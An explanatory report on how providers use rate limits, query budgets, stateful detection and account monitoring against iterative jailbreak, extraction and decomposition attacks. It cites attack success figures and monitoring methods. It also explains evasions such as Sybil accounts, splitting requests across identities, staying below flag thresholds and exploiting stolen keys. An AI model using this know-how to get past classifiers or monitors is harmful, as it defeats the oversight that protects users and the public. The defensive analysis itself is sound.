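# Rate limits, query budgets and account-level monitoring against iterative attacks on AI models

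## What are iterative attacks, and which safeguards count queries?

An iterative attack sends an AI model many queries and uses the answers either to choose the next query or to build up a result piece by piece. Companies that sell access to models try to stop these attacks with rate limits, query budgets, account-level monitoring and bans, which are based on how many queries an account sends and what those queries have in common. Many also use trained filters to detect whether a single query or answer is harmful. The central question is whether the limits, monitoring and bans still protect anything once such a filter has failed.

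Most people use large AI models as hosted models, which a company, called the provider, runs on its own servers. A user opens an account, sends a query through an app or a programming interface, and gets an answer. The user never holds the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so can learn about the model only by querying it. Security researchers call this black-box access. Opening an account usually requires at least a phone number or a valid credit card, and several defences depend on this small obstacle.

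Providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. To catch jailbreaks, providers add content classifiers, separate trained models that read the query or the answer and judge whether it is harmful. Several developers use them to withhold dual-use biological information and some kinds of help with hacking, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026).

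An iterative attack is a loop in which the attacker sends a query, observes the response, and then either adjusts the query and tries again or stores the answer and moves on to the next item. Even a bare refusal gives the attacker one bit of information. Because each query yields so little, the attack can take a great many of them. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, estimates that fooling a model by trial and error takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. An attacker with a ready-made jailbreak, however, may need only one query, which controls that count queries won't detect.

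### Three kinds of iterative attack

The first kind of iterative attack is the search for a jailbreak. For example, a museum might instruct its chatbot to keep the answer to a treasure hunt secret. A visitor asks forty times, rewording the question each time based on the last refusal, until the chatbot reveals the answer.

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. Someone might ask a hosted chess model for its move in 200,000 positions and then train their own chess program on the replies. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it counts as extraction when the provider has not authorised it. OWASP notes that the number of queries grows with the variety of inputs the copy must handle, so copying a chess model takes fewer queries than copying a general assistant.

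Task decomposition splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. For example, a pupil whose school's homework assistant refuses to write essays could ask it for an outline, then some facts, then help with an opening sentence, and assemble the essay at home. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) distinguishes this from jailbreaking because no single answer has to be prohibited, and the harm comes from combining the answers. Attackers can also spread the requests across separate accounts, so that a monitor that checks one conversation at a time finds nothing wrong in any of them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to fix this weakness in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

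The three attacks leave quite different traces. A jailbreak search tends to leave a long run of similar queries, many of them refused. Extraction leaves a large volume of traffic, possibly with no refusals. Decomposition may leave only a handful of ordinary-looking questions, so it is the hardest of the three to catch by counting queries.

### One user, three controls

Suppose a user wants to send 10,000 variations of one question.

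A rate limit caps the number of queries, or the amount of text, that a user may send per unit of time. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries take about 167 hours, or a week, at one query a minute. The user can still send them all, but the provider has a week in which somebody might notice the attack.

A query budget caps the total number of queries. With a budget of 2,000 queries and the same pace, the user runs out after a day and a half and cannot finish from that account. A budget can also cover only one kind of query, such as those the content classifier has blocked, in which case most people asking ordinary questions would never reach the limit.

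Account-level monitoring assesses an account by its queries over time and needs no fixed allowance. It might flag the user at the fiftieth near-copy of the same question, after which the provider can slow the account, question its owner or ban it. Suppose a second user sends 10,000 unrelated sentences for translation in the same week. A rate limit and an overall budget would treat the two users alike. Monitoring can tell them apart, but it can also misclassify them, and its false-positive rate (the share of legitimate queries or users that it flags) determines how many honest customers are wrongly flagged.

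Real limits are far looser than one query a minute. OpenAI's developer guide, *Rate limits*, lists 5,000 requests and one million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute for customers on the lowest paid tier, on most of its current models. At that rate, 10,000 queries of 200 tokens each take about two minutes. OpenAI lists abuse first among its reasons for the limits, but its example is somebody flooding the service, and its other reasons are fair access and server load. The company also sets monthly usage limits, from $100 on the free tier to $200,000 on the highest, which act as a query budget measured in money. Both kinds of limit apply to a whole organisation, so a business with thousands of users has to monitor those users itself.

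### Stateless and stateful safeguards

What the three controls share is memory. A stateless safeguard judges each query alone, while a stateful one remembers earlier queries. Sabolić and colleagues put the difference formally. A stateless classifier $C$ computes its verdict on the query $x_t$ from that query only:

$$C(x_t) \in \{0,1\},$$

where 1 means reject. A stateful classifier $C_s$ also consults a stored state $S_{t-1}$, and then updates it by a rule $U$ that the defender chooses:

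$$C_s(x_t, S_{t-1}) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A rate limit keeps little state beyond a counter that resets every minute. A budget keeps a running total, and monitoring keeps some record of the queries themselves. The content classifiers that providers run today are mostly stateless, as Sabolić and colleagues observe, so the nine-hundredth attempt in a search gets the same scrutiny as the first.

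The formula allows $S$ to contain either one account's queries or everyone's. Much of the history of these defences is a shift from the first to the second.

### From login lockouts to image classifiers

Counting attempts is much older than AI. The US standards agency NIST requires online services that follow its login rules to disable a password or code after no more than 100 failed attempts in a row on one account. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains the number as a compromise. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a stricter limit would force more forgetful but honest users into account recovery.

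Login lockouts work for two reasons that don't apply to a hosted AI model. First, a failed login is unambiguous, whereas a refused query may come from an attacker, a nurse or a novelist. Second, a lockout counts failed attempts on the account under attack, so a thief gains nothing by opening other accounts. On a hosted model, the account belongs to the attacker, who can open another.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) dealt with the first problem by looking for similar queries instead of failures. They studied image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. An attacker tries to make an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no important difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. With black-box access, this takes a long series of queries, each slightly different from the one before, which ordinary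 users have little reason to send.

Their defence keeps each user's queries for a limited time. A neural network $E$ turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, in such a way that images which look alike get similar lists. For each new image $x$ the system finds the 50 most similar images $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ in that user's history and averages the distances:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2 .$$

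If $d(x)$ falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of a stream of ordinary training images.

The two standard attacks Chen and colleagues tried still succeeded every time. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. That works out to an alarm roughly every 51 queries, about as early as a rule that needs 50 earlier queries can fire. The attacker loses an account with each alarm, so Chen and colleagues measure security by the number of accounts an attack needs. The standard attacks need at least 200 accounts to get a single picture mislabelled, and the most effective attack they could design against their own system needs 97. Storing the query history is cheap. A user who sent images nonstop at 1,800 queries a minute, the cap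 on Google's image service at the time, would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost 14 cents a month to store.

Whether 97 or 200 accounts is a lot depends on what an account costs. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that it costs almost nothing. Its attacker has many accounts and network addresses and switches to another after each ban. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many users. The Blacklight defense therefore compares each image with all the images the service has recently received, regardless of who sent them.

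The system compares fingerprints of images because comparing whole images would be too slow (23 minutes to check one image against a million on the researchers' server). To make a fingerprint, it rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes, then slides a short window along the image and scrambles the contents of each window with a secret one-way function. This produces thousands of numbers, of which the system keeps 50 by a fixed rule. Unrelated images share almost none of their 50 numbers, and the system flags any two images that share more than a set number.

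Li and colleagues also changed how the system responds to a flagged query. Blacklight refuses the query but leaves the account open, because a ban would seriously harm a wrongly flagged customer while barely slowing an attacker with spare accounts. In their tests it flagged most attacks after two to six queries, and even the attack that took longest to detect was flagged after fewer than 40 on average. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the 2019 defence, a persistent attacker succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, because that system clears its history after every alarm and so catches only about one attack query in fifty. The comparison is a little unfair to the older design because it assumes accounts are free, while that design relies on attackers having to pay for them.

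Any such system needs a threshold for how similar queries must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more disguised attacks but also flags more innocent users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of these defences can reach. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that attackers defeated the defences by adapting to them.

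Later work on image classifiers tries to reduce the false alarms. A fixed security camera sends many similar frames of the same corridor, which a similarity detector mistakes for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check, on the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the classifier's confidence in its label changes in a pattern over the series, whereas it should vary without a pattern over a series of camera frames. Once the first check has gathered at least 15 similar queries, the method uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for such patterns, to decide whether to flag them.

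On a test set of large photographs mixed with camera stills, 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged at its default settings were harmless. With the second check, the share was 6%. Lee and colleagues could eliminate Blacklight's false alarms by retuning it, but this cut the share of attack queries it caught from 91% to 54%. Their own system caught all of them, but it was slower, needing about 45 queries on the large photographs to identify an attack, where Blacklight had typically needed a handful. The trial was small, with 20 attack sequences for each type of attack.

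Language models are harder to defend this way. An attacker can reword a sentence freely, so the defender has to compare meanings, whereas an image defence compares pixels. Sabolić and colleagues also point out that honest users of a language model often send similar requests.

### Why add a second layer

Providers combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches harmful queries that get past the first. Suppose a content classifier misses one harmful query in ten, and account-level monitoring also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, meaning that monitoring is equally likely to miss a harmful query whether or not the classifier missed it, one harmful query in a hundred gets past both. If monitoring misses exactly the queries that the classifier misses, one in ten gets past both, the same as with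 the classifier alone.

Logins are an example of the good case. NIST requires services to reject passwords that appear on a list of common ones. If a weak password is missing from the list, the cap on attempts still applies, because it counts wrong guesses regardless of the password's strength. A rate limit on a hosted model likewise counts queries regardless of their content. Monitoring that works by adding up the content classifier's alarms depends on the classifier, so it misses an attacker whose queries set off no alarms.

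## How far can a limit on queries slow an attack?

How much a query limit slows an attack depends on how many queries the attack needs and how many the limit allows. Many jailbreak searches in published tests succeeded within a few hundred attempts, fewer than today's limits allow in a minute.

### What a limit can count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits both requests and tokens, as OpenAI does, because a request can range from three words to a whole book. According to its developer guide, *Rate limits*, an account's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum rather than resetting at fixed intervals. A limit of 60 requests a minute may therefore work as one request a second, and a short burst can exceed it.

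A daily or monthly spending cap allows more queries the less each one costs. At one cent a query, $500 a month buys 50,000.

A query budget can also apply only to a sensitive topic, such as dangerous pathogens. A limit of twenty queries a month on that topic would inconvenience some biologists but almost nobody else.

A growing delay makes a user wait longer after each blocked query. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, the waits add up to 17 minutes after ten blocked queries and 12 days after twenty. An honest user who sets off the filter twice waits three seconds in total.

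OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic may grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer who already sends a million input tokens a minute should increase that rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic rises faster, the service may reject queries even when the customer is within every other limit.

### What one large provider allows

Anthropic publishes these standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its current models. They apply to a whole organisation, and the spending cap covers all the models the organisation uses.

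| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Anthropic gives both misuse and capacity as reasons for its limits, but capacity explains their details better. The input-token limit doesn't count text that Anthropic's servers have stored from an earlier request. Such text takes little compute to process but is no less dangerous than new text. Limits also rise automatically as an organisation uses the service more, and the largest customers negotiate their own limits, with no monthly spending cap.

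The closest thing to a safety limit is the "Evaluation" tier, where a new organisation may start with lower limits. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The limits rise once the organisation has built up a history.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

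$$P(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N .$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 63% chance after 1,000. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example with $p = 0.01$, where the chance is about 1% after one attempt, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. The model is equally safe in all three cases, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts.

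A provider can turn the formula round to find the cap it needs. To keep the attacker's chance below a small risk $r$, the cap must be roughly

$$N \le \frac{r}{p} .$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.001$ of success, a cap of ten attempts keeps the risk that at least one succeeds to 1%. A classifier that lets through a tenth as many harmful queries would allow a cap ten times as high at the same risk.

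### From queries to days

If an attack needs $Q$ queries and the attacker has $A$ accounts, each limited to $r_d$ queries a day, it takes

$$T = \frac{Q}{r_d A}$$

days. At 1,000 queries a day, 250,000 queries take one account 250 days and 100 accounts 2.5 days. The price of an extra account therefore decides much of what the limit is worth.

The times are much shorter at the published limits. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute, so one organisation could send 250,000 queries in about an hour. If the answers average 200 tokens, the output token limit increases this to about two hours.

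The spending cap is a tighter constraint than the per-minute limit, and may slow a very long search by months rather than hours. An attack of 250,000 queries fits within a $500 monthly cap only if each query costs no more than a fifth of a cent, and queries to a leading model can easily cost more. At one cent a query, the attack would use up five monthly caps. An attacker who reaches the Scale tier avoids this delay, since its $200,000 cap would pay for 20 million such queries a month.

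Any such delay has little value unless the provider uses it to stop the attack or repair the weakness.

### How success grows with attempts

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly, mainly because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times on the leading models of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests succeeded when asked once and plainly, 41% succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

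If every attempt at every request had the same chance $p$ of success, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a $p$ of about 0.5%, and 10,000 attempts would be practically certain to succeed. The measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 78%, which means that some requests were harder to get through than others.

Newer work uses smaller tests to try to predict how often attacks succeed over many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested three kinds of attack on two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Within 1,000 attempts, between 72% and 100% of the requests succeeded. In three combinations of attack and model they examined more closely, reaching a 95% success rate took between 223 and 484 attempts per request, well within a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

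Feng and colleagues found that trying each request 100 times, estimating its own $p$ and putting that into the formula gave results 12 percentage points too low on average. A request with a true $p$ of 0.003 has a 74% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. The tester then records its $p$ as zero and predicts that it will never succeed, although it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A provider that tests its model this way will set its cap too high.

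Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. They derive a law for the attack success rate within $N$ attempts, ASR@$N$:

$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the attack, the model and the set of requests. This brought the average error down to under two points.

The law also implies that a moderately tight cap may achieve little, because easy requests succeed within a few attempts and the cap mostly blocks the hard ones. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a value that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, an attack that succeeds on 90% of requests within 1,000 attempts would still succeed on 75% under a cap of 100 attempts per request, and on 37% under a cap of ten.

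Researchers dispute how far such curves can be extended. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law, a formula in which some measure of failure shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study with 400 requests and about 10,000 attempts at each, found that no fixed power law holds. It attributes part of the reported pattern to the few hardest requests in a small test set. The dispute matters more for a forecast at a million attempts than for setting a cap, because at least half of the requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts in all three studies.

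Mistakes in grading can also inflate these figures. An automatic grader that wrongly marks one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 1,000 attempts, by the same formula as before. Hughes and colleagues had people check every answer the grader flagged. Feng and colleagues compared two automatic graders, which gave success rates of 98% and 88% for one attack.

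### Figures for current models

Current models resist single attempts much better than earlier ones did. Most of the recent figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser. These figures show how repeated attempts affect a strong safeguard, though they don't carry over directly to jailbreaks by users.

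Anthropic published such figures in September 2026 in the system card (a report on the testing of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an earlier version of the test with 28 scenarios, reported in July in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column is calculated from the rate for one attempt, using the formula for independent attempts.

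| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts, measured | Within 15 attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Fable 5.1, the formula uses the exact count of 5 successes in 7,124 runs. Fifteen attempts multiplied the attacker's chances by 6 to 12. The formula overstates the increase for the weaker models because a few easy scenarios account for many of the successes.

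Gray Swan also gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios. Anthropic then turned on an extra safeguard that inspects the content an agent takes in. The success rate dropped to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. The safeguard was therefore of little use against an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, though it would have been much more useful with a low cap on attempts.

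That test was hard on the model because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target so well and risks detection with every further attempt. In the runs without the extra safeguard, all the successful attacks came through an older model, which answers when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks Fable 5.1.

The effect of repetition also depends heavily on the task. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 included a coding test in which no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

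Rate limits do little against prompt injection itself, because the queries run on the victim's account. An attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts without using any of their own query allowance.

### How much an answer reveals

The discussion so far has assumed that an attacker's thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who learns from the answers becomes more likely to succeed with repeated attempts, and how quickly depends on what the service reveals.

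Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, put this into numbers. Let $T$ be a fact that the attacker wants to find out, such as whether an attack works, and let $Z$ be everything the attacker sees in reply to one query. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing $Z$ reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$. If no query can leak more than $I_{\max}$ bits, an attacker who accepts a probability of failure $\varepsilon$ needs at least

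$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries. For a 5% chance of failure the numerator is 4.3 bits. At a hundredth of a bit per query the attacker needs at least 432 queries, and at a tenth of a bit, 44.

Kaneko and Baldwin then measured three kinds of attack on seven models, with at most 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the text of the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning, which providers also do to hinder copying, therefore slowed these attacks about as much as cutting the query allowance to a thirtieth would.

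For attackers who adapted to the answers, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the queries they needed, as the theory predicts. Attackers who followed a fixed approach needed far more queries and showed no such pattern. The measurements are better evidence about jailbreaks than the proof is, because the proof concerns working out a hidden fact, while someone looking for a jailbreak needs only one input that works.

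At a minimum, a service reveals whether it allowed or blocked a query. This signal carries at most one bit, and much less when the outcome is nearly always the same. If one query in a thousand gets through, it carries about 0.011 bits. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute still defeated strong classifiers in 2026 using only this signal.

A provider can keep its refusals close to this minimum by using the same short message whatever the reason and never naming the rule that a query broke. This also makes refusals less helpful to honest users. A nurse whose question about an overdose gets a bare refusal, for example, doesn't learn how to rephrase it. A provider can't go below the minimum while it still serves customers, because anybody who receives a useful answer knows that the query got through.

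Delaying answers slows an attacker who learns from each one much more than an attacker who doesn't. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps and each step depends on the previous answer. At ten seconds a step, the search takes under three hours. With a ten-minute delay, it takes about a week. An attacker who simply repeats attempts without learning from the answers can send all 1,000 queries at once and have every answer ten minutes later, so a cap on volume is still necessary.

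Honest customers would tolerate such a delay only for some work. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer batch services for customers who can wait for their answers. These services return answers slowly, but they have high caps because they are meant for large volumes.

### Attacks that need few queries, or none

A query cap cannot stop an attack that succeeds before reaching it. Of the jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues found within 10,000 attempts on Claude and GPT models in 2024, 53% to 71% came within the first 100. On GPT-4o, the 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests, so a monthly spending cap of $500 would not have stopped them.

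An attacker can also search for an attack on one model and use it on another. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent with attacks that people had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios, although the attacker had only ten attempts at each. With Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, none succeeded. A query limit on the new model doesn't cover queries sent to the old one, and if the attacker searches on a model running on their own computer, no provider counts the queries.

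Reusing a jailbreak may still take several queries, because models' outputs are partly random. When Hughes and colleagues repeated inputs that had already worked, they got a harmful answer about 20% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time, so a cap would have to be below ten queries to make much difference.

### How low can a cap go?

Ordinary customers need far more queries than that. Somebody who types one message a minute for eight hours sends 480, so a chat service could cap messages at 500 a day and few people would notice. At $p = 0.001$, 500 attempts still give an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once each day.

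AI agents need much higher query limits, because an agent sends a query at almost every step as it reads a file, changes it, runs a test and reads the result. A programmer running five agents, each sending a query every ten seconds, would send 14,400 queries in an eight-hour day and reach a daily cap of 1,000 in about half an hour. A company with 200 such programmers would send nearly three million queries a day through one organisation's account.

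Bulk jobs need even more queries. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 queries in a batch, and a retailer might use one to sort customer reviews by topic. At 1,000 queries a day, a full batch would take more than three months.

A business that builds a product on a hosted model can set tighter caps on each user than the model's provider can, because it knows what its users do, while the provider sees only their combined traffic. OpenAI advises such businesses to give each user a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it. For example, a travel company whose customers each ask its chatbot five questions a week could set a cap of fifty.

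A provider that wants a cap of ten has to apply it to a narrow class of queries, such as blocked ones or those about pathogens. A cap on blocked queries works well against a jailbreak search, since most failed attempts count towards it. But it has the same weakness as monitoring that adds up a classifier's alarms, and an attacker who arrives with a working jailbreak may never have a query counted. A cap on all queries would count that attacker's queries, but the provider has to set it high enough for the programmer's five agents.

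## How do providers monitor and ban accounts?

A cap on all queries has to be high enough for honest customers, so a provider that wants to stop an attacker needs a way to identify the attacker's account. Automatic systems do most of the monitoring and enforcement by counting each account's risky queries, sending warnings and cutting off access. Employees review some accounts by hand and investigate a few in depth.

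### From a flagged query to a lost account

OpenAI publishes the steps of the procedure it introduced with GPT-5, its main model of 2025. A classifier sorts every request by risk. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

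Suppose a homework-help company runs on the model, and a few of its users keep asking how to make poisons. OpenAI emails the company a warning, and the company then has about a week to find those users and stop them. If it ignores the warning, the service stops working for everyone, including students who only used it for homework.

A week's notice is reasonable for a business but far too long for a jailbreak search, which can finish within minutes at today's rate limits. OpenAI also has faster measures. Answers often appear on screen as the model writes them, but if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can withhold the answer until extra checks are complete and show nothing if the answer fails them. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user from its models altogether.

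The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* applied the procedure to "GPT-5 and forward". OpenAI has further rules for two specialist models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, because it puts them in the two highest risk classes for hacking ability in its safety policy. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an account whose suspicious activity passes a threshold may temporarily lose access while OpenAI reviews it. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask for access back before "the 7-day period" ends. These seven days seem to be the length of the suspension, whereas in the general procedure they are the time a customer has to react.

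People who use OpenAI's own apps also face extra checks on questions about biology and hacking. OpenAI explained in June 2026 that what users see depends partly on the account's recent activity. The same question may therefore get an immediate answer on one account and a delay on another. Some versions of the apps told users that their conversations had "multiple flags". According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a delay alone doesn't mean the company has found a violation.

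Anthropic says it warns users whose queries appear to break its rules. For customers who connect their own software to its models, the warnings depend on violations across the whole account. It may ban an account for repeated violations, for other breaches of its terms or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Neither company's guidance states how many flags lead to a warning or a ban. Publishing the number would let attackers stay just below it, but without it honest customers can't tell how close they are to a warning or a ban.

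### Telling a business's users apart

When a business such as a homework service sends all its users' queries through one account, the provider can't tell which user asks about nerve agents every evening.

OpenAI lets a business attach a safety identifier to each query, a code that stays the same for each user. It recommends making the code by hashing the user's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters, which is hard to turn back into the input. OpenAI can then link a user's queries over time without learning who the user is.

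The identifier also affects who loses access. Under the rules for the cyber models, a business that sends no identifiers may lose access for all its users. If it sends them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

Identifying and blocking individual users depends on the business's cooperation. Identifiers are optional, and OpenAI relies on the business to stop blocked users from registering again. For visitors who haven't logged in, the business can send a session ID, but a block then lasts no longer than the session. OpenAI still holds the whole organisation responsible for repeated violations, which limits what a dishonest business could gain by inventing identifiers.

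A mistaken block can be hard to undo. In its general guide, OpenAI states that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

### Reviewing an account as a whole

Some harmful uses contain no query that a classifier would flag. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic gave the example of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic had recently released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button looks the same whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm. Adding up a classifier's scores doesn't help if every click scores close to zero, but thousands of clicks on unrelated advertisements reveal the fraud.

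Anthropic monitors accounts with a method called hierarchical summarisation. A language model first condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report describes the kinds of work the user does and the harm that might result, citing interactions as examples. It also includes a harm rating, which Anthropic uses to decide which reports a person should read. If the reviewer agrees that something looks wrong, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if this check confirms a violation.

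The first stage is necessary because a single interaction, including screenshots, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. Their summaries, at 300 tokens each, total 90,000 tokens.

The summariser can also catch harms that nobody listed in advance. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which its instructions didn't specifically cover. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms would probably miss them.

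Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and found 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole accounts highly reliable too, but give no figure and don't estimate how many harmful accounts the method missed. The study hardly tested the method against determined attackers, because the worst misuse it found, apart from the work of known testers, was a little advertising spam.

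Investigators can also use evidence from outside the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Many of the scammers' queries were for ordinary office work, such as translating messages between supervisors and staff or updating a website. Others were status reports listing each victim's "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. At least one user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

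In another case, the users of a group of accounts asked for short comments complaining that data centres were raising electricity prices. Any one of the comments could have come from an annoyed householder. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces them to a probable Chinese influence campaign. The users wrote their instructions in Chinese, hid their location and uploaded a report on their own strategy. Investigators also found the comments posted on X by accounts that were probably fake.

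Stolen accounts are a different problem because the owner is honest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the secret codes that let software use an account, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To catch this, the provider has to notice that an account with an innocent history has started to behave differently. Banning the account also cuts off its owner.

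An attacker may have done much of the damage before investigators act. Anthropic uses what it learns from each case to improve its safeguards, and shares information with the authorities and other companies when it sees fit. But the attacker can still carry on elsewhere. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

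### Why busy accounts get flagged by mistake

Automatic bans are much riskier for large customers than for small ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate queries, and the provider acts against any account with five flags. An honest customer who sends $n$ queries can expect $\lambda = 0.001\,n$ flags. If the mistakes are independent, the number of flags $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events. The chance of at least $k$ flags is

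$$P(X \ge k) \approx 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}.$$

With $k = 5$, this gives:

| Legitimate queries | Expected flags | Chance of at least five flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 97% |

At 14,400 queries a day, the programmer with five AI agents would almost certainly reach five flags before going home.

The provider can raise the threshold for busy accounts. At 20 flags, the customer with 10,000 queries has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching it, close to that of the customer with 1,000 queries under the old threshold. But the higher threshold makes harmful queries easier to miss. If an attacker sends five harmful queries and all of them set off the classifier, they reach the threshold of five on a quiet account by themselves, but on the busy account they reach 20 only if there are also at least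 15 false alarms, which happens about 8% of the time. A key stolen from a large customer is therefore especially useful to an attacker.

Safety identifiers ease this problem. If the 10,000 queries come from 500 users who send 20 each, the provider can keep a threshold of five for each user, and almost no honest user will reach it. Identifiers don't help when one programmer runs five busy agents, because all the queries come from one user. For such accounts, the provider can give more weight to the most serious flags, or use the threshold only to choose which accounts a person should review.

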